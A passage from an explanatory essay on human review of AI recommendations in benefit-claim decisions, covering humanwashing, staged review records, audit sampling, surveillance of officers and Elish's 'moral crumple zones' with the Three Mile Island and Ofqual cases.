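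American law therefore requires the decision-maker to consider the evidence, but seldom lets anyone ask her whether she did. This makes contemporaneous records more important, because a viewing log can be evidence of what she did without anyone questioning her. It is less certain how much an American court would infer from such a log, given that the Court accepted so little reading as sufficient in 1938. The Secretary had at least read the agencies' briefs, so he knew the best arguments against his order. An officer who relies on an AI summary may not know them, because the tool that recommends the refusal also controls what she learns about the claimant's side.

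### Does good evidence make a bad tool respectable?

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people appear unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. In his view, the policies therefore legitimise faulty tools and give agencies and suppliers a way to avoid accountability. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports that he gave the *Financial Times* a more mundane reason, that reviewers have many cases to check on a tight schedule.

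The argument implies that Version C could do harm in Mr Doyle's office. Suppose the tool wrongly recommends refusal for 20% of people whose condition varies from day to day, and careful officers catch half of these errors. The office could produce an impressive file for every claim, yet 10% of these claimants would still lose money they should have received. The files would also make it easier for the office to keep using the tool.

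This objection is largely right about rules that require only that a human be present. It is weaker against rules that require evidence of what the human did, since that evidence can also count against the tool. A critic could use Version A's log to prove that the review was a formality, and planted-error tests can show the office that its officers miss half of the errors. But Green's deeper point still holds, because evidence about the officer can't justify having bought the tool. Mr Doyle's file can't replace the step Green proposes, in which an agency justifies its use of an algorithm, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and submits that justification to public review before adopting the algorithm.

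*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of the phrase "human in the loop". Humanwashing, named by analogy with greenwashing, means using the phrase to make a system look safe without disclosing what the person contributes. The paper traces the loop to engineering, where an operator receives information from a machine's sensors and sends instructions back to the machine. Decision systems usually lack that return path. For example, a refusal does not go back to the GP and the physiotherapist to correct what they send next time.

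Wilson and colleagues also argue that the law has encouraged the label. If a rule covers only decisions made without human involvement, an institution can gain by claiming that a human was involved and leaving the details vague. They cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which people working with AI performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone, with losses in decision tasks. They advise readers to ask what effect the human has and whether there is evidence of it. If no effect is evident, they consider the claim of human involvement likely to be humanwashing.

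That test works well for an office but poorly for a single file. In Version C the officer and the tool agreed, so she had no visible effect on the outcome, and a strict reader would have to call her careful review humanwashing. Her effect appears only in the 14 claims where she disagreed with the tool. The comparison in the review is also demanding, because an officer with a tool can do better than the officer alone and still do worse than the tool alone.

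### Staged records

Institutions can learn from any rule about evidence what they would need to fake. To reproduce the record in Version C, for example, an institution could have the officer paste in a plausible first view, wait 11 minutes, reveal the output, and hold the notice overnight.

A language model can write a convincing note about Mr Doyle's operation in seconds from the same 11 documents, so an office that wants people to believe its notes also needs records that are hard to fake.

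Results from planted-error tests are harder to fake if someone outside the unit designs the cases and keeps the answers, because a pasted note doesn't help an officer catch an error she hasn't looked for. Tribunal decisions on past overrides are also useful because the office doesn't write them.

Outside access to the logs also helps if the outsider chooses the files. An office that picks its 20 best examples from 1,000 proves almost nothing. If 10% of the files are staged and an auditor draws 20 at random, she has about an 88% chance of getting at least one staged file. She still has to recognise it, for example by comparing the time of the note with the time the officer opened the documents. Claimants' representatives might reasonably ask for the same access to their own clients' logs.

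An office determined to commit fraud could still defeat these checks by falsifying its viewing logs as they are made or by warning staff when test cases arrive. But it would need more people to cooperate, any of whom could later describe what happened. Most offices would find it easier to let officers read the files.

### Surveillance and blame

The log in Version C records an officer's morning to the minute. If a manager used it to rank staff by speed, the slower officers would soon learn to work like the officer in Version A, and records meant to prove careful review would have helped to end it. Even without that misuse, most people think less well when software times every document they open.

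Part of the answer is to collect less. Version C relies on a few facts: which documents she opened, her first view, when the output appeared, what she decided, when the notice was sent, and what happened to her overrides. Webcams and keystroke counts would add little. Janssen predicts that extra logging will improve oversight less and less unless the records also contain the legal labels and relations an investigator needs, but nobody has tested this prediction yet.

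The office can also restrict who uses the log. It might open individual records only for a complaint or an audit, and give managers figures for the whole unit. Managers then couldn't spot an officer who approves everything, so an auditor would have to check for this. The office should also keep the log out of appraisals of speed, because they would penalise overrides.

Detailed logs can also make the officer a "moral crumple zone", the operator who takes the blame when the system fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) traces this pattern in several well-known accidents.

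One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, and within two weeks a newspaper headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. The operators did make errors, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator. They had to infer it from the level in another tank, and they misjudged it because that tank stayed full. Managers had also ignored repeated problems with the filters where the chain of failures began.

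Elish studied accidents and their press coverage, not office decisions, but Version A would lend itself to the same kind of story. The log identifies one officer and times her to the second, and a reader would probably conclude that she was careless. It contains nothing about the people who set up her morning. The office should therefore keep records of their choices as well:

| What happened in Version A | Whose choice to record | What the record should contain |
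|---|---|---|
| She spent 75 seconds on 64 pages | The manager who set the daily target | The target, and the reading time the manager assumed |
| The draft reasons were ready for her to accept | The official who approved the screen design | The alternatives considered, such as judge-first |
| The notice left after one second | The official who approved the sending rule | Why there was no holding period |
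| The tool recommended refusal | The executive who bought the tool | Test results, known weaknesses and any warnings from staff |

The EDPS gives an example in which the important facts were at this level. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in the UK, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Minutes of its meetings might have shown experts studying the problem closely, but an investigator would have needed the document that set out the group's powers to learn that the experts couldn't act on their findings.

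Institutional records can be staged too, and senior people have more influence over what goes into them. Staff should therefore be able to add to them. If the officer in Version A had emailed her manager in April to say that 84 seconds was too short to read a medical file, the office should keep that email for as long as it keeps the log, and give both to anyone who investigates Mr Doyle's refusal.
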